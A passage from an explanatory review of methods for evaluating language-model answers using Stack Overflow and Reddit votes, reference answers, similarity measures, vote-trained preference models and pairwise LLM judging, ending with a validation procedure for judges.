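Shah and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own answers when judging, by comparing the marks each model gave its own answers with the marks other models gave those answers. With references, none of the six models showed a significant preference for its own answers. Without references, two did, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.039. The researchers suggest that references may remove the bias. However, two p-values just under 0.05 in six tests are weak evidence of bias without references, and the non-significant results with references do not show that bias was absent.

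### New questions and old references

StackUnseen, a companion test, uses newer questions to avoid contamination. Its first edition covered September 2023 to March 2024, and the researchers later added questions up to May 2024. Every model they tested did worse on it. Acceptance rates fell from 95.5% to 83.0% for o1-preview, from 88.0% to 61.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 54.4% to 22.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two tests.

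Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to new technology and questions that the models had not seen in training. The questions may also have become harder. Developers report taking fewer simple questions to Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. To separate these explanations, a researcher could match old and new questions by difficulty or have experts attempt both sets.

Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?*, a company blog post from October 2025, raises the same problem. It reports 25 months of StackUnseen results, in which a given model did about 12% to 14% worse each year. The company sells licences to its data and uses the post to promote that data as a reference for evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that models need fresh questions. The post does recommend that people spot-check the automatic judgements.

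If the accepted answer is out of date and a model recommends the newer method, a judge that treats the reference as correct will mark the better answer down. This can also happen when the reference is current, since the experts in the Reddit study often preferred answers by a 2022 model to highly upvoted human ones. The judge's instructions should allow it to disagree with the reference, and an evaluator should check some of the cases where it does.

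Using several references reduces the risk of rejecting a valid alternative. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *LINKAGE*, tested this approach on 500 questions from Yahoo! Answers. Human assessors had given the top grade to an average of 5.8 answers per question. The method gives an LLM judge eight references, sorted from best to worst, and asks where a new answer ranks among them. With a small Mistral model as judge, the Kendall correlation with human grades was 0.36, compared with 0.22 when the judge saw the references but scored the answer directly. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.28.

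The improvement therefore depended on the judge. The ranked answers were also human-written, and they were sorted by assessors' grades. Sorting by votes would misplace some answers, especially those close in rank. For code, it may be better to give the judge several unranked answers that pass the same tests.

### Similarity to human answers

A cheaper approach is to measure how similar a machine-written answer is to human ones. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such measures can identify answers that fit the question, and whether they can rank the models that wrote them. It used 11,528 questions posted in September 2025 on AskReddit, a Reddit forum where most questions ask for opinions or experiences. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered the questions, and the researchers compared each answer with every direct reply to the same question.

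For a baseline, the researchers paired each question's replies with a model's answer to a different question. A useful measure should score real answers well above these mismatched ones. They expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and used the same statistic for the largest gap between any two models.

| Measure | Real versus mismatched answers | Largest gap between models | Same gap after adjusting for length |
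|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | About 2 | Below 0.1 | Negligible |
| BERTScore precision | About 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Cosine similarity turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the directions of the two lists. It easily identified answers to the right question, but gave all five models almost the same score. BERTScore precision compares words in context and measures how well the human reply covers the words in the model's answer. It appeared to separate the models, but it ranked them almost in order of average answer length, from shortest (12 words) to longest (33 words).

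To adjust for length, the researchers fitted one regression of score on word count across all five models and analysed the residuals. But if a model gives better answers because it is concise, this adjustment removes part of that advantage along with the bias.

With MoverScore, another measure of similarity in meaning, the gap between models was 0.37 before the adjustment and 0.34 after it. The measures could therefore detect differences other than length, but no measure was among the best at both tasks.

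Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the measures missed real differences in quality or the models were about equally good. Three LLM judges also found only small differences between the models, which fits either explanation. The judges agreed closely with one another (α of at least 0.85), but half of the answers they scored were mismatched ones, which are easy to recognise. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they would agree on the better of two relevant answers.

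Krishnappa and colleagues used all the direct replies, not just the most upvoted, so RECOM does not test votes. Its lesson still applies when the top-voted answer is the reference. A false answer can use nearly the same words as a true one, and a correct answer that takes a different approach can look unlike the reference.

### Systems that build on popular comments

A comparison with votes is also less informative when the system under test had access to the votes or selected material that they had made prominent. Reddit Answers is one such system, as it searches Reddit's discussions, selects comments and writes a single response from them. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions from 20 advice forums to Reddit Answers, three times each. They then collected the full discussions behind the responses, a total of 14.7 million comments.

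Within the same discussion, the median selected comment scored higher than 91% of comments, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Of the selected comments, 92% replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. Selected comments also appeared earlier, at a median of 1.2 hours after the post rather than 5.9 hours. Only 0.5% of them scored zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

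If Reddit Answers favors top-voted comments as sources, high agreement between its responses and those comments would partly reflect that choice and would not be evidence that the comments were right. The early votes and position that made the comments prominent would influence the evaluation twice, first through the system's sources and again through the comments used for comparison.

The system's preferences only partly match the voters'. Both favoured formal language and disfavoured accounts of personal experience. A comment's score, age and place in the discussion accounted for about half of the system's preference for formal language and 37% of its tendency to avoid personal experience. The rest seems to come from the system itself or from an unmeasured factor, such as how directly the comment answered the question. Voters slightly rewarded toxic language, while the system slightly avoided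 it among comments of similar visibility.

The writing step also reduces the use of first-person words such as "I" and "my", from 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the responses. A measure trained on the style of popular comments might therefore score the comments and the response differently even when they give the same advice.

Goyal and colleagues also found that the same question often led to different responses. For questions from the larger forums, two runs used exactly the same source posts only 42% of the time. When the posts were the same, the responses were nearly always the same too. An evaluation based on one response per question may therefore reflect the particular search as much as the system.

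### Training a preference model on votes

A model trained to predict votes can score any text, including text unlike anything the voters saw. Rosset and colleagues trained a small model, with about 220 million parameters, on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. When they used it to score machine-written answers in 2023, it rated answers based on relevant web pages below human answers written for different questions. They attribute this to differences in style, noise in the votes and the lack of truly irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange pages.

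They then created more training pairs by rules that made one answer the intended winner:

- an answer to the question over an answer to a related question
- a ChatGPT answer that used relevant web pages over one written without them
- a truthful ChatGPT answer over a corrupted version
- a ChatGPT answer based on relevant passages over one based on irrelevant passages
- a ChatGPT answer that combined the two top-voted human answers over a human answer with fewer votes

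To check the rules, the researchers asked annotators to judge samples of the pairs. The researchers dropped any type of pair for which annotators chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. Annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers with web pages to those without them only 57% of the time, apparently because ChatGPT could already answer many of the questions without the pages.

The main test used 500 questions that needed research, such as how biodiversity benefits society. Several language models answered them, some using web searches, and at least three annotators compared each pair of answers. The table shows the trained model's agreement with the majority of annotators.

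| Training pairs | Agreement on machine-written answers |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Votes and off-topic answers | 34.2% |
| Adding answers based on web pages | 56.5% |
| Adding corrupted answers and irrelevant passages | 65.9% |
| Adding combined answers | 66.8% |

Agreement below 50% is worse than guessing, so the vote-trained model had learned preferences that tended to be the opposite of the annotators' on these answers. For example, annotators preferred GPT-4 to ChatGPT on 94% of questions, but the vote-trained model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs. With all the added pairs, it agreed on 82%. Its overall agreement of 66.8% was about the same as GPT-4's 65.4%, though GPT-4 also rated some pairs as ties.

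The improvement may partly come from the model learning to recognize ChatGPT's writing. In several types of added pair, ChatGPT wrote the winning answer and a person wrote the losing one. The fully trained model preferred ChatGPT's combined answer to the top-voted human answer 97% of the time, while annotators did so 80% of the time on a smaller sample. The researchers found that even a version with 7 billion parameters was vulnerable to overfitting on length and style. When they trained that version with GPT-4's estimates of how much better each winner was, its preference for the combined answer fell from 99% to 59%, well below the annotators' 80%.

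The gains were also smaller on 17,622 pairs of answers by WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that searched the web. The small model's agreement with human preferences rose from 51.1% with votes alone to 58.1% with all the added pairs, while always choosing the longer answer gave 56.7%. Votes can thus supply much of the training data for a preference model, but the model also needs examples of good and bad machine-written answers, and it needs to be tested on text from systems not represented in its training data.

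### Rankings from pairwise preferences

The best recent evidence in favour of preference data comes from tests with known correct answers. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) used five such tests, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and factual questions. For each test, 10 to 27 language models answered in free text. An LLM judge, which was not shown the correct answers, then compared pairs of responses and chose the one it was more confident was right.

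The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength θᵢ and assumes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

A difference of 1 in strength corresponds to the stronger side winning 73% of comparisons. The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the choices.

On four of the five tests, this ranking disagreed with the ranking by accuracy on only 6% to 9% of pairs of models. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On the fifth test, which covered obscure facts, the judge itself answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, and the rankings disagreed on 20% of pairs. When the same judge instead marked answers right or wrong one at a time, the disagreement rose to 38%.

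This is surprising, because in 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge's choices there were still informative, since weaker models also tended to write worse answers in other ways. Some failed to stop after the final answer and repeated themselves. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding such repetition to one answer reduced its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. There was no clear effect when exactly one answer was correct. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for related models changed the rankings only slightly.

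A simple example shows how a ranking can be right when individual choices are unreliable. Suppose that model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 28% of questions and only B on 18%. On the other 54%, they are both right or both wrong. If the judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time when there is just one, and otherwise guesses, A wins

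0.28 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 52%

of comparisons. With thousands of comparisons, that is enough to put A first. But if the judge likes B's style and picks A only 45% of the time when correctness can't decide, A's share falls to 49.3%, which puts B first.

Remeli and Hardt therefore support using preference data to rank models over many questions when the judges' biases do not consistently favour the weaker models. They do not show that votes correctly rank the answers to a single question. Their judges were language models that compared two answers directly, without the scores and positions that influence Stack Exchange voters. The researchers also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, but report that this had a limited effect on the results.

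The finding may not extend to open-ended questions, where people can reasonably disagree about the best answer, or to models trained specifically to win comparisons. A high rank also does not mean that a model is good, because the comparisons will produce a winner even if every model fails a question about encryption.

### A procedure for machine-written answers

A researcher who wants to use votes in such an evaluation could proceed as follows:

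1. **Collect the answers to be judged.** Use recent questions and the models under comparison, with several answers per question if a model's output varies. Votes can help choose questions that matter to readers, and highly voted answers can serve as references once someone has checked that they still work.

2. **Score correctness separately.** Use tests, current documentation and experts, as for popular human answers, and record the result before asking which answer is clearer or more useful.

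3. **Validate the judge on machine-written answers.** Experts should label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdict, the author or any votes, and at least some of them should work without the reference. For a judge that is right about 84% of the time, 136 labels give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 takes about 570. Report separately how often the judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones, and do so for each model, because a judge may be more lenient with one model's style.

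4. **Control for length and style.** Compare the judge with the "longer first" rule, then check whether its choices hold up on pairs of similar length. A more direct test is to change the wording or formatting without changing the content, and to change one fact without changing the style. A good judge should respond to the changed fact and mostly ignore the changed wording.

If the judge passes these checks, it can compare the clarity and usefulness of answers already known to be correct. If it fails on one type of question, such as security, the researcher can send those answers to experts and use the judge for the rest.
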